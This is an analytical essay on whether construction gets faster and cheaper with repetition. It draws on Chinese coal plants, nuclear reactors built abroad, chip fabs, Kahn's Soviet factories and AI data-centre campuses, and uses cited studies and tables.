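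North China Electric Power University's *Study on Economics of Coal-fired Power Generation Projects in China* explains why companies kept building coal plants. Coal prices had fallen more than regulated electricity prices, so in 2015 a new 600-megawatt unit earned 0.05 to 0.08 yuan per kilowatt-hour above its full cost in most of the provinces studied. The central government had also given the provinces authority to approve new plants. Companies added 52 gigawatts of coal capacity that year, although thermal generation fell by 2.3%.

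A standard design can become less suitable as the grid's needs change. In 2025 Chinese companies commissioned 52 coal units of 1,000 megawatts or more, which made up at least two-thirds of that year's new coal capacity. Qin, Shearer and Schaepe (2026), in *Built to peak*, point out that engineers design such units to run steadily. But as wind and solar power grow, the grid increasingly needs plants that can raise and lower output quickly. Companies keep ordering the big units partly because the government pays for capacity by the kilowatt, regardless of flexibility.

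### Learning in a model of future plants

Recent work on Chinese coal plants estimates learning component by component. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cost outlook of coal power with CCS and BECCS*, forecast the cost of electricity from plants that capture their carbon dioxide, a technology that China has tried at only a handful of sites. They split the initial cost C₀ into shares s₁, s₂ and so on, one for each component, and give each share its own learning exponent:

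C(X) = C₀ · [s₁·(X/X₀)⁻ᵏ¹ + s₂·(X/X₀)⁻ᵏ² + …]

X is the capacity built so far, and X₀ is a threshold below which experience brings no savings. Wang and colleagues set X₀ at 4 gigawatts for supercritical plants with capture and 7 for ultra-supercritical ones. They also assume that efficiency improves until builders have completed 100 gigawatts and then stops improving. The cost would therefore follow an S-shaped path, staying flat at first, then falling, then falling more slowly. The shape comes from these assumptions rather than from the costs of finished plants.

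The capacity at which learning is assumed to begin has a very large effect on the forecast. At a medium learning rate, electricity from a supercritical plant with capture starts at $113 per megawatt-hour. If learning begins with the second plant, the cost falls to $42 by 100 gigawatts. If it begins only after 20 gigawatts, the cost falls to $83. The learning rate is the same, but capacity doubles more than seven times after learning begins in the first case and just over twice in the second. Anyone who forecasts savings from a new plant design also has to guess when learning begins, usually without data.

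Wang and colleagues treat ordinary supercritical and ultra-supercritical units as mature because China has built more than 100 gigawatts of each. They forecast no further fall in cost. As a check, they compare the model's end point with actual electricity costs, which run from $35 to $55 per megawatt-hour for supercritical units and from $40 to $60 for ultra-supercritical ones. Those ranges are so wide that many different learning curves would end within them.

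At the medium learning rate, better efficiency (burning less coal for each kilowatt-hour) accounts for 43% to 51% of the forecast savings in plants with carbon capture. A study of construction costs alone would leave out these savings.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured efficiency gains from experience in China's existing coal fleet. The coal burned per kilowatt-hour fell by 1.1% to 1.8% with each doubling of manufacturing experience and by 1.7% to 2.1% with each doubling of operating experience. Together these effects account for 26% of the improvement in the national average between 2000 and 2017. Most of the rest presumably came from replacing old, small units with larger ones that run hotter.

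### How long a unit takes to build

China commissioned 78 gigawatts of coal power in 2025, the most in a decade, and started construction on another 83, according to Qin and colleagues, who used a database of coal plants worldwide. They trace the 2025 completions to a burst of approvals in 2022 and 2023, after power shortages alarmed the government. The midpoint of that burst came about two and a half years before the middle of 2025. Some of that time passed before work began on site, so a typical unit probably takes around two years to build, compared with about 65 months for a Chinese reactor.

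Companies had 291 gigawatts under construction or approved but not yet started. At 78 gigawatts a year, finishing it all would take 3.7 years. That is a rough upper limit on construction time, because the total includes projects that had not begun.

These estimates come from yearly totals and are too coarse to show whether construction times kept falling after the 2000s or levelled off. The mix of units has also changed. If a 1,000-megawatt unit takes longer to build than a 300-megawatt one, crews could be getting faster at each size while the average stayed the same. Owners also have reasons to hurry or wait that are unrelated to their builders' skill. In 2025 many rushed to propose new projects before the next five-year plan could restrict them, even though coal plants were generating less electricity than the year before.

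Even if learning has continued, its effects would now be very hard to see. China had 1,267 gigawatts of coal capacity in operation after the 2025 additions, so a record year raised the total by less than 7%. At a learning rate of 10%, that would cut costs by about 1% in a year. If construction time followed the same curve, a unit that takes 24 months would finish about a week sooner, and a single late delivery of boiler parts could delay a project by more than that. At the 2025 pace, China would need 16 years to double its fleet and cut costs by another 10%.

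## Taking a proven design to a new country

Building a similar coal plant in another country helps show why China's are cheap and quick to build, because the design stays roughly the same while the workers, suppliers and regulator change. Another unit in China adds little evidence, since the country has already built so many. The best-documented cases of taking a design abroad are four recent reactors: the Korean APR1400, the Chinese Hualong One, the AP1000 from the American company Westinghouse, and the EPR (European Pressurised Reactor) from France and Germany. China was the first country to finish an AP1000 or an EPR.

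| Design | Plant | Months from first concrete to commercial operation | Cost (dollars per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APR1400 | Saeul 1 and 2, Korea | 98, 120 | 2,400 |
| APR1400 | Barakah 1 to 4, United Arab Emirates | 105, 107, 101, 110 | 5,700 |
| AP1000 | Sanmen 1 and 2, China | 113, 107 | 2,440 |
| AP1000 | Haiyang 1 and 2, China | 109, 103 | not published |
| AP1000 | Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 124, 125 | 15,000 |
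| EPR | Taishan 1 and 2, China | about 108 | 3,220 |
| EPR | Hinkley Point C 1, Britain | 133–144 (planned) | 17,300 (estimate) |
| Hualong One | Fuqing 5, China | about 69 | about 2,000 |
| Hualong One | Karachi 2 and 3, Pakistan | 69, 71 | about 4,000 |

The AP1000 figures are from an Idaho National Laboratory study, *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The costs of the Korean, Emirati and EPR plants are from Heikkilä's master's thesis, *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules* (2025), and the Hualong One costs are from Liu's talk at Harvard. These figures are in prices of different years and may not all cover the same items, so only the large differences mean much.

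Location affected cost far more than it affected construction time. Vogtle, in the United States, cost about six times as much per kilowatt as Sanmen, in China, but took only about 15% longer to build than the four Chinese AP1000s. The four units at Barakah, in the United Arab Emirates, took 106 months on average, slightly less than the two at Saeul, in South Korea, but cost more than twice as much. Karachi's reactors, in Pakistan, took about as long as China's Fuqing 5 but cost twice as much.

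Wages and prices explain much of the cost difference for the EPR. Heikkilä estimated the cost of Taishan and Hinkley with a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that adjusts an American reactor's costs item by item. Excluding delays, the estimates were $7,300 per kilowatt for Hinkley and $2,300 for Taishan. Differences in design and site accounted for only about $400 of that gap. The rest came from assuming that Chinese construction workers earn 18% of American wages and that materials cost 25% less in China.

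With an allowance for delays and rework, the model predicts a cost of $3,000 for Taishan, close to the actual cost, and $11,500 for Hinkley, about a third below the current estimate. The model therefore leaves much of Hinkley's cost unexplained.

The price of an exported plant probably includes the seller's profit and allowance for risk, while a state utility at home reports what it spent, so the two are hard to compare. Estimates of the gap also differ. Brokerage figures in Asia Business Daily's *Why Are Korean Construction Companies Gaining Attention* put Barakah at 7.5 billion won per megawatt and Korea's own APR1400s at about 4.5 billion, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.4. Saeul 1 took more than three years longer than planned, and Barakah 1 entered service in 2021 instead of 2017, although the brokerage credits Korea with meeting its deadlines at both sites.

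"Proven" is also too strong a word for most of these designs at the time. Builders poured the first concrete for Barakah 1 more than four years before any APR1400 entered service. Construction of Vogtle 3 began more than five years before the first AP1000 was finished, and Karachi 2 began three months after Fuqing 5. The builders abroad could learn from problems at the first site only as those problems came up. Each comparison is therefore between two early attempts at a design, and a true copy of a plant that already works might do better.

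### Redesign for a new regulator

Hinkley Point C, in south-west England, is the best-known case of a design that changed when it was taken to a new country. EDF started with the drawings for Flamanville 3. In Construction Briefing's *Hinkley Point C nuclear plant costs could rise to £46bn*, the project's managing director, Stuart Crooks, says that adapting the design to British regulations required 7,000 changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

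Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examined this claim but could not identify the 7,000 changes in detail (ONR, 2024). It believes that about 5,000 date from basic design work between 2014 and 2018 and the other 2,000 from detailed design in 2019. Only 7% of the later group had a significant impact, and some of those affected cost, not safety. The formal assessment of the design, which ended in 2012, had led to 82 changes. Many of the others came from experience at other EPRs or from the site itself. ONR had already said in its *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024) that its requirements were not the main reason for the extra steel and concrete.

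Some design changes clearly came from ONR's assessment, although EDF has a reason to blame the regulator and ONR has a reason to defend itself. In the original design, the control and safety systems all ran on software, and one company had developed the technology for both, so a single bug could have disabled both. ONR wanted more independent systems, and regulators in several other countries reached similar views. ONR accepts that the changes took more effort than the designers had estimated.

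Heikkilä's model gives rough costs for the more visible design changes. A duplicated control system adds about $330 million to Hinkley's direct costs, and a taller outer containment adds about $180 million. Together they make up less than 5% of the total direct cost. The model leaves out most of the 7,000 changes, and a change can cost much more than its materials if it delays other work.

Adapting a design can turn it into a new one. For the Czech Republic, Korea's nuclear company KHNP is offering the APR1000, a smaller relative of the APR1400. To suit European rules, it has a second containment and a core catcher, a structure under the reactor that would hold molten fuel after an accident. The core catcher must be installed before most of the building above it. In Heikkilä's model, work on the upper containment starts in month 24, compared with month 14 for the APR1400. The smaller reactor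 takes just as long to build and costs about 40% more per kilowatt. Nobody has built an APR1000 yet, so the Czech plant will be the first of its kind despite the Korean reactors before it.

### Drawings, suppliers and crews

The American AP1000 projects went badly mainly because their builders started before the design was finished. At V.C. Summer in South Carolina, an audit by the engineering firm Bechtel found that the design was "often not constructible". The owners abandoned the two half-built reactors there in 2017 after spending more than $9 billion. The licence for Vogtle assumed a complete design, so many later changes needed the regulator's approval. Spangler and colleagues counted 187 requests for such changes between 2012 and 2022, almost the whole construction period.

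The builders could not have used the Chinese drawings unchanged. American reactors had extra protection against aircraft impact, which the first Chinese units lacked. Chinese engineers were also still redesigning and retesting the coolant pumps, which was one cause of the delays at Sanmen and Haiyang.

Suppliers were another problem. The AP1000 design relies on large factory-made modules that cranes lift into place. The supply chain for the American plants involved dozens of companies around the world, and inspectors found inadequate quality checks at the module factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Crews had to correct faulty modules, which reduced the promised time saving.

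Liu thinks China's low costs do not carry over to exports because a customer abroad gets the design without the domestic suppliers and steady government support. The doubled cost in Pakistan is consistent with his view, but a higher profit margin could also explain it. American officials seem to have a similar concern about Korean reactors. According to Kim and Hwang (2026), in *South Korea Reluctant to Insist on U.S.-Style Nuclear Power Plants*, the APR1400 has an American design certificate but no established suppliers in the United States. The US government prefers the AP1000 and wants work on ten to start by 2030.

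Crews matter most where the work depends on practice. Kwak and Lee (2024), in *Comparison of APR1400(Shin-Hanul 1,2) and AP1000(Vogtle 3,4) construction*, traced how work moved up through the building at Shin Hanul 1 in Korea and Vogtle 3, using 768 recorded activities for Vogtle and equivalent data from KHNP. Each project was slow at a different stage:

- **Concrete.** At Vogtle, it took about four years from the first foundation concrete to reach ground level inside the containment. At Shin Hanul, most of the structure was complete within three years.
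- **Equipment.** At Shin Hanul, crews were still installing pipes, cables and machinery more than three years after the structure and reactor vessel were in place.
- **Testing.** The period between the first pressure test and fuel loading was shorter at Vogtle, even though part of it fell in the pandemic.

Kwak and Lee recalculated Vogtle's schedule under different assumptions. Separating work on the outer building from work inside it would have saved nearly 11 months, and pouring concrete at the Korean rate would have saved much more. They conclude that the AP1000 is not inherently impractical to build.

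The comparison involves two designs as well as two countries, which weakens it. The AP1000's modules and open roof forced crews to work in a strict order, which may have slowed concrete pouring as much as inexperience did. Rework after design changes probably also explains some of the slow pouring. The long Korean testing period reflects a licensing dispute and a change of government, so it is little evidence of how well the testing crews worked.

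The staff who run a plant also need training. Korean contractors had largely finished Barakah 1 by early 2018, but its new Emirati operator did not receive a licence until February 2020, partly because it was still preparing its staff. A study of the builders' work would not include this delay of about two years.

### Does learning start again in the new country?

If the gains from repetition depend on local crews, suppliers and inspectors, the second unit in a new country should improve on the first. Barakah is the simplest test because the same builders built all four units on one site. Construction took 105, 107, 101 and 110 months, which shows no trend. The units entered service one a year from 2021 to 2024, the pace the owner had wanted. The falling costs that Locatelli and NEA reported are better evidence of learning at Barakah than its schedule.

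Vogtle's units show the same contrast between construction time and other measures of learning. Unit 4 took 125 months and unit 3 took 124, and Spangler and colleagues found no consistent reduction in the time between milestones. But the US Department of Energy reports that unit 4 was about 20% cheaper, that its key tests took 38% to 76% less time and that engineers received about half as many requests to resolve problems. The milestone dates could not reflect these gains because the same workers moved from one reactor to the other, so any delay at unit 3 also held up unit 4.

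China's AP1000s offer the strongest sign of local learning. After the first four units, Chinese engineers produced their own version, the CAP1000. More than 80% of its content is Chinese, and they changed it to avoid the supply problems and ill-fitting modules of the first series. Builders began nine of these units between 2022 and early 2025. Spangler and colleagues compared the average number of days from first concrete to five early milestones:

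| Milestone | First four Chinese units | Later Chinese units | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary building module in place | 143 | 74 | 48% |
| Steam generator module in place | 314 | 197 | 37% |
| Water tank module in place | 684 | 346 | 49% |
| Reactor vessel in place | 1,249 | 547 | 56% |
| Top of containment in place | 1,641 | 797 | 51% |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the improvement. Construction of the first CAP1000 began in June 2022, less than three years before the study ended, so a unit as slow as the first series could not yet have reached the top of its containment, and the average includes only the faster units. This affects the first two rows less, and they still show large gains. None of the nine units was finished when the study came out in 2025, but their owners planned to build each in about 56 months, roughly half the time of the first series.

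Much of this improvement is the one-off saving from a finished design, and it came between one series and the next. Within the first series, the first unit to start took 113 months and the last took 103. The gain was modest because all four units were waiting for the same pumps and design decisions.

The table also suggests that experience with the design transferred poorly from China to the United States. Vogtle 3 began nearly four years after Sanmen 1, yet it took longer. The Chinese builders who had worked through the problems at Sanmen and Haiyang moved on to the CAP1000, with many of the same suppliers and the same regulator.

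### Britain's second and third attempts

At Hinkley, builders completed the first reactor's base in June 2019 and the second's a year later, according to World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report*. Spencer (2026) reports in *Why building a copy gives Sizewell C an advantage* that construction of the second unit is about 30% more efficient. Spencer, who represents Sizewell C, the planned copy of Hinkley on England's east coast, does not define efficiency, so the figure could refer to labour hours, time or something else. Crews also installed 26 ready-made concrete rooms in the second unit, up from 4 in the first, which is easier to check.

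The project as a whole has been delayed repeatedly. World Nuclear News' *EDF highlights Hinkley Point C's positive impacts* reports that the first unit's start date moved from the end of 2025 to 2027 and then to 2030. When EDF set the June 2027 date, it estimated the risk of further delay at 15 months, about half the delay that followed. The estimated cost has risen from £18 billion to £35 billion, both in 2015 prices, according to BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026).

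The latest 12-month delay at Hinkley Point C comes from installing pipes, cables and machinery, while civil works are progressing on both units, according to Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike*. Liu found the same division among Chinese contractors, who got faster at structures but not at equipment. If this pattern also holds in Britain, a 30% gain on the second unit's concrete may bring its opening forward by much less than 30%.

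Sizewell C will test whether experience carries over between sites in the same country. About 85% of its above-ground design is the same as Hinkley's, and Spencer says that it will use an established supply chain and experienced teams. SpaceWar reports an expected cost of £38 billion in 2024 prices. Hinkley's £35 billion is about £46 billion in the same prices. On these estimates Hinkley costs 21% more than Sizewell C, which is near the bottom of the 15% to 55% range that EDF and Framatome gave for the extra cost of a first plant.

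Two things could reduce the saving. First, Sizewell's managers plan to change the building method, using 195 prefabricated rooms across the two units, automated off-site welding and new ways of fixing steel. Spencer describes this as changing how they build, not what they build. But the crews' experience from Hinkley is in how to build, so some of it will not apply. Second, with only two reactors to build, there is little time to recover from a disruption.

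The second is the supply chain, where repetition has not yet improved quality. The French factory making Sizewell's reactor vessels has had more reports of parts that did not meet the specification than it had for Hinkley's (Pashby, 2026, *More issues reported during manufacture of Sizewell C’s reactor vessels*). Stricter checking could explain the increase even if the work is no worse, but a repeat build should at least not need more corrections.

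No one will know the result for a long time. Stephen Thomas, an energy policy professor who wants the government to cancel both projects, argues in Policy Brief's *Abandon Hinkley Point C, Sizewell C and Wylfa* (2026) that above-ground work at Sizewell is three years away and that the plant might open around 2040.

### A forecast for American AP1000s

Spangler and colleagues also forecast what the next American AP1000s would cost, using the spreadsheet model that Bolisetti and colleagues had built. They treated Vogtle's two units as the first plant, removed the estimated effects of the pandemic and Westinghouse's bankruptcy, and adjusted the model until it matched the remainder. These are projections for plants that nobody has built:

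| Two-unit plant | Overnight cost (2024 dollars per kilowatt) | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, adjusted | 14,400 | about 9.5 years |
| Second | 10,000 | 7 years |
| Third | 7,800 | 6 years |
| Fourth | 6,200 | 5.5 years |

Most of the forecast saving comes from avoiding the problems that occurred at Vogtle. Between the first plant and the tenth, less rework is expected to cut the cost by 35% of its original level, better labour productivity by 16%, and experience and standardization by 13%. In a more optimistic scenario, based on China's record, the cost falls by about 60% from the first plant to the second, and by only another 17% over the next eight.

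The forecast cost falls 38% from the second plant to the fourth, a single doubling of the number built. Reactor fleets elsewhere have shown learning rates of around 8% per doubling, so the forecast depends on overruns continuing to disappear for several plants in a row. Spangler and colleagues call their figures preliminary and unsuitable for investors. They also say the gaps between projects must not be too long. If the next American crews start in 2028, four years after Vogtle opened, they would retain between 5% and 23% of the earlier experience at the rates of forgetting Thompson estimated for the Liberty shipyards.

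### Chip plants and a coal plant

TSMC, which makes most of its chips in Taiwan, has had mixed results abroad. It began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, more than three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about a year less, from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production in December 2024. Both took longer than the industry average of about 22 months.

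The Japanese plant makes older types of chip, which need simpler equipment, so the country is not the only difference. But TSMC blamed much of the delay in Arizona, where installing its specialized machines was again the slow stage, on a shortage of workers who could do that work. In 2023 it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan.

The process itself transferred much better. In early 2025 TSMC told investors that yields in Arizona were comparable with those in Taiwan, which is consistent with Intel's experience with Copy Exactly. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the plant is now contributing to profits.

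Later Arizona plants have not gone up noticeably faster so far. In December 2022, TSMC announced that it had started building the second, with production due in 2026. It now plans to start installing equipment in late 2026 and reach volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That is nearly five years after the announcement, although TSMC can slow a plant when demand is weak, and the second one uses a newer process. The third is due to receive equipment in September 2027, and TSMC broke ground on the fifth in December 2026. If American contractors are learning, the third and fourth plants should go up faster.

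Construction of China's coal plant at Sahiwal in Pakistan went much more smoothly. Two Chinese companies, Huaneng and Shandong Ruyi, began main construction of its two 660-megawatt units in July 2015, and both were running by the middle of 2017. This took about two years, probably as long as a similar unit takes in China. The owners, the main contractors and the equipment were Chinese, and Pakistan's government wanted the plant quickly to relieve power cuts.

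At Sahiwal, Karachi and Barakah, the companies that had built the design at home also ran the project abroad and brought much of their supply chain, and the host government was a committed customer that did not ask for a major redesign. At Vogtle, by contrast, American firms were building their first new reactors in decades, and at Hinkley most of the British workforce and many suppliers were new to nuclear work. The comparison is imperfect because the countries where the original builders ran the project also had cheaper labour and fewer ways for opponents to delay it.

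### Albert Kahn's Soviet factories

The original team can work at only a few sites at once, so a large programme abroad has to rely more on drawings and training. The Soviet Union tried this during its first five-year plan. In 1929 it hired Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect who had designed Ford's largest car plants, to design a tractor factory in Stalingrad. American firms made the steel frame and shipped it in pieces, and the factory opened in June 1930.

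Kahn's firm then became the main adviser on Soviet industrial building. It sent a few dozen people to Moscow, where they set up a design office, produced standard drawings and trained several thousand Soviet engineers and draughtsmen. When the contract ended in 1932, the office had worked on more than 500 factories. No American firm could have staffed that many sites, and with standard drawings the office did not have to design each building from scratch.

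The Stalingrad factory was built quickly, in about a year, but production rose slowly. The factory was supposed to make about 2,000 tractors by the end of September 1930 and made 43. Many of its workers had come straight from farms and had never used a machine tool. It reached its planned daily output only in the spring of 1932, nearly two years after it opened. The ramp-up took longer than construction, and the drawings did little to shorten it.

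## Repeated designs in data-centre construction

Albert Kahn's office reused standard drawings for hundreds of Soviet factories. The largest such programme today is probably the construction of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Outsiders can follow it closely because permits list what companies plan to build and satellite images show crews clearing the ground, closing the roof and installing cooling equipment.

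Epoch AI, a research institute, uses these images and permits, along with company statements, to date each stage at the largest AI sites. Some of its dates are estimates. If nothing else shows when a building opened, Epoch assumes that it started operating 150 days after the roof was finished, or later if power or cooling was still missing. The time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

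### What a template fixes and what stays local

A data centre has three layers: the site, the shell (structure, walls and roof) and the systems that supply power and cooling to the computers. Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros (2026), in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, estimate how long each stage takes for a conventional building with 50 megawatts of computers, and which stages factory-made parts can shorten:

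| Stage | Months | Effect of factory-made parts |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12–13 | None |
| Groundwork and foundations | 4–6 | Small |
| Structure and shell | 2.5–4.5 | Large, because panels and frames arrive finished |
| Installing power and cooling | 7–11 | Large, because whole rooms arrive wired |
| Commissioning | 3–8 | Small, because the full system exists only on site |

A template fixes the shell, the power and cooling blocks and the layout of the halls. The data-centre company QTS, for example, repeats a block that pairs 1.5 megawatts of battery backup and switchgear (the equipment that routes and cuts off current) with a 2.25-megawatt generator. It adds more blocks for a bigger building. Its newer design repeats whole halls of 60 megawatts.

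The ground, grid connection, water supply and permits differ at every site. Some places also require special emissions controls on backup generators. Another builder, EdgeConneX, estimates that a common design lets it complete 30% to 60% of the permit drawings before adapting them to a site. Changing the design for a customer can add about eight weeks of engineering.

### Factory-built modules and early orders

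Data centres built with power and cooling modules use factory-made parts more extensively than most other construction. A power module is an electrical room that a factory wires, tests and ships as a unit. In Bontigui and colleagues' model, installing power and cooling in a 50-megawatt hall takes about 600,000 hours of site labour. Factory-built modules cut that to 225,000 hours and shorten construction by about 36%, or roughly eight months. Construction time falls by a smaller percentage than site labour because the factory still has to do the work.

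The 36% figure is a calculation for one reference building and excludes permits. It is well below the 60% and 85% that some suppliers advertise, mostly because those figures cover single systems. Some operators and contractors also told Bontigui and colleagues that modules had been unreliable, and repairing them on site can take up all the time they saved.

Transformers and switchgear take 12 to 18 months to arrive, about as long as building a fully modular data centre, so a company that orders them only after choosing a site may have to wait for them however fast its crews work. Ordering earlier works only if the next building can use the same equipment. QTS buys these items before any particular building needs them and stores them in about 7 million square feet of warehouses in Kansas. Compass, which makes most of each building off site, has agreed to buy up to 1,500 switchgear units from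 Siemens over five years.

### Successive buildings at four companies

Epoch's records give the following times for some of the best-known projects. Power here means the electricity that the computers can draw.

| Project | Site work began | In operation | Months | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, New Albany, building 1 | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 | at most 76 |
| Microsoft, Atlanta, buildings 1 and 2 | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | 321 |
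| Microsoft, Wisconsin, building 1 | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | 369 |
| xAI, Colossus 1, first phase | April 2024 | September 2024 | 4 | 139 |
| Stargate, Abilene, building 1 | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 |
| Stargate, Abilene, building 2 | May 2024 | December 2025 | 19 | 103 |
| xAI, Colossus 2, first phase | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 239 |
| Meta, New Albany, tents 16 to 20 | June 2025 | November 2026 (expected) | 18 | about 128 |

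The best test of repetition is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe put up eight buildings, each with 103 megawatts of computers that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that buildings 3 and 4 took about 16 months, the same as building 1, but Epoch chose their opening date partly to match building 1. It dated the last two buildings by assuming that they would progress as fast as building 3. Neither estimate can show whether the crews were getting faster.

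Buildings 3 and 6 give a better comparison. Building 3 had some of its chillers (large cooling machines) in late September 2025, but it was apparently still not running on 22 April 2026, when Oracle said that 200 megawatts were in operation. Its last stage took nearly seven months or more. Building 6 had no chillers on 24 March 2026, and Oracle had delivered it to the customer by 10 September, less than six months later.

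So the later building was probably faster, but practice may not be the reason. Building 3 seemed to have all its equipment by January, so it may have been waiting for chips or electricity. Crusoe also had many more people on site later in the project. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that about 3,000 people worked there in July 2025. The workforce peaked at more than 9,000, after Crusoe had raised wages by 30% to attract workers.

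The records can also be used to check announcements. Crusoe said at the end of September 2025 that the first phase was live, and the energy-project tracker Cleanview lists all 200 megawatts as operating from that month. But satellite images from the same week show construction equipment around the second building, which Epoch thinks opened in late December. Epoch has also been too optimistic. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch had expected 600 megawatts by 1 April 2026 and moved the date to late May after Oracle's statement.

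#### xAI's two Colossus sites

Elon Musk said in September 2024 that xAI had built its first 100,000-chip Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* broadly supports this, counting about 131 days from the first visible work to Musk's announcement. But Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* reports that all the chips did not run at the same time until later that month. xAI also fitted the cluster into a former Electrolux factory, so the 122 days exclude the shell and much of the groundwork. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) are too generous in *xAI's Colossus 2* when they say the first cluster was built from scratch.

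The second site, Colossus 2, had a larger first phase that took longer to open. Both sites gained about one megawatt of computing power per day of work in this phase, so experience from the first site did not visibly speed up the start of the second. Colossus 2 grew faster after that. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had 946 megawatts after about 15 months, while Colossus 1 had 340 at the same age. Epoch estimates that xAI had also spent nearly three times as much on Colossus 2, including the chips.

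Building the first site quickly led to some rework. In 2025 xAI began replacing the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers, and Epoch estimates that this reduced the site's usable power from 340 to 268 megawatts for several weeks.

#### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft presented its Wisconsin data centre in September 2025 as the first of many "Fairwater" sites and Atlanta as the second, according to w.media's *Microsoft launches “planet-scale AI superfactory” in Atlanta* (2025). Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the architecture as repeatable worldwide. But Atlanta was under way first and opened six months earlier, so the Wisconsin team could learn from it only while building their own site.

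The second pair of buildings at Atlanta opened eight months after the first, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Epoch gives no separate starting date for the second pair, so the gap may reflect a later start and is weak evidence of construction speed. In Wisconsin, Microsoft had already levelled the ground for the next group of buildings when it switched to a new nine-building layout, before the first site was half finished (Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*).

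Meta changed its method the most. Its first five buildings at New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years each, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. In 2025 it began putting computers in long tents with aluminium frames and fabric walls. The tents use factory-made power and cooling modules and have no backup generators (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025, *Meta Superintelligence*), so part of the gain in speed comes from building less.

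Crews may have built the tents faster with repetition. In the northern part of the site, they began clearing land for one group in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* records finished roofs on all five tents in January 2026. Work on the next group started between January and March, and almost all of those tents had roofs by May. The images are months apart, and crews may have prepared the ground for the second group earlier, so the size of any gain is uncertain.

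#### The wider industry

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due to open in 2025, tracked by satellite. The median project took five months less than in earlier years, and large projects were at least as fast as small ones. SynMax credits standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures such as tents. SynMax did not compare first and later copies of a design, and it sells the tracking service that produced the figures.

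The fastest project was one of Meta's tent sites, but Meta's 11 projects were slower on average than the industry's.

### New chips interrupt the series

Builders can reuse a data-centre design only as long as the computers it houses stay similar. Servers in ordinary data centres commonly use about 10 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds them. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, so builders have to supply each row with far more current. They also have to pipe liquid to the chips, because air cannot carry away that much heat from such a small space.

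By 2022, Meta had used the same H-shaped building for about a decade. In December of that year it stopped work at Temple, Texas, during a worldwide pause in its building programme, according to DCD's *Meta resumes construction of Texas and Idaho data centers*. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* reports that Meta later demolished the half-built building and started again with a new design. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* attributes the change to the old design's low power density.

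Alan Duong, who led Meta's data-centre redesign, said the new buildings would cost 31% less and take half as long from groundbreaking to operation (DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era*). His team removed several layers of switches and breakers between the transformers and the computers and made room for both air and liquid cooling. He hoped the buildings would need no major upgrade for at least 15 years.

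Meta's later permanent sites do not show a halving of construction time. Two buildings at Eagle Mountain in Utah took about 26 months from land clearing to operation, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*. Meta began using tents about a year after it adopted the new design.

Stargate's series at Abilene also ended after eight buildings. Vantage is developing another Texas campus, where Epoch AI expects ten buildings of about 140 megawatts each, the last in late 2028. Suppliers and managers can reuse some of what they learned at Abilene, but these buildings are a third larger.

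The move from alternating-current supply at 415 or 480 volts to 800-volt direct current for future racks is already under way. Bontigui and colleagues write that engineers know how to repeat designs for the existing system but not yet for the new one. Each project has to work out its own arrangement because the available reference designs are immature. Equipment stockpiled for the old system may also be less useful in the new one.

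In Terwiesch and Xu's model, a factory can postpone a change until it runs the current recipe well. A data-centre owner has less choice, because customers want the newest chips as soon as they are available. Some builders therefore standardize only the parts that chips affect least. Aligned Data Centers uses the same power modules and chilled-water loop everywhere, and changes the cooling equipment between that loop and the racks. The air-cooled version handles up to about 50 kilowatts per rack, and the liquid-cooled version handles more than 350.

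Chip makers now also publish templates. In March 2026, Nvidia released a reference design for buildings that will hold its Vera Rubin chips, covering power, cooling, controls and structure. If every builder used it, firms could learn more easily from each other's projects, though they would still have to relearn some of the work if each chip generation brought a new edition.

### Cost per megawatt

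There is less evidence of learning in costs than in construction times. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a fully modular 50-megawatt hall would cost about $13.5 million per megawatt in 2026, about 8% less than the $14.6 million for one built on site. Both estimates are for the same year, so they show the effect of the building method, not a trend over time. QTS estimates that competition for workers has raised construction costs per megawatt by 20% to 30%, which would outweigh the saving from modules.

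Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the filing put the cost of the first two clusters at xAI's Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, removed the line. The figure is so low that it probably leaves out costs that other builders count.

Epoch's cost estimates cannot settle the matter, because they value every Abilene building at the same $3.9 billion, including chips.

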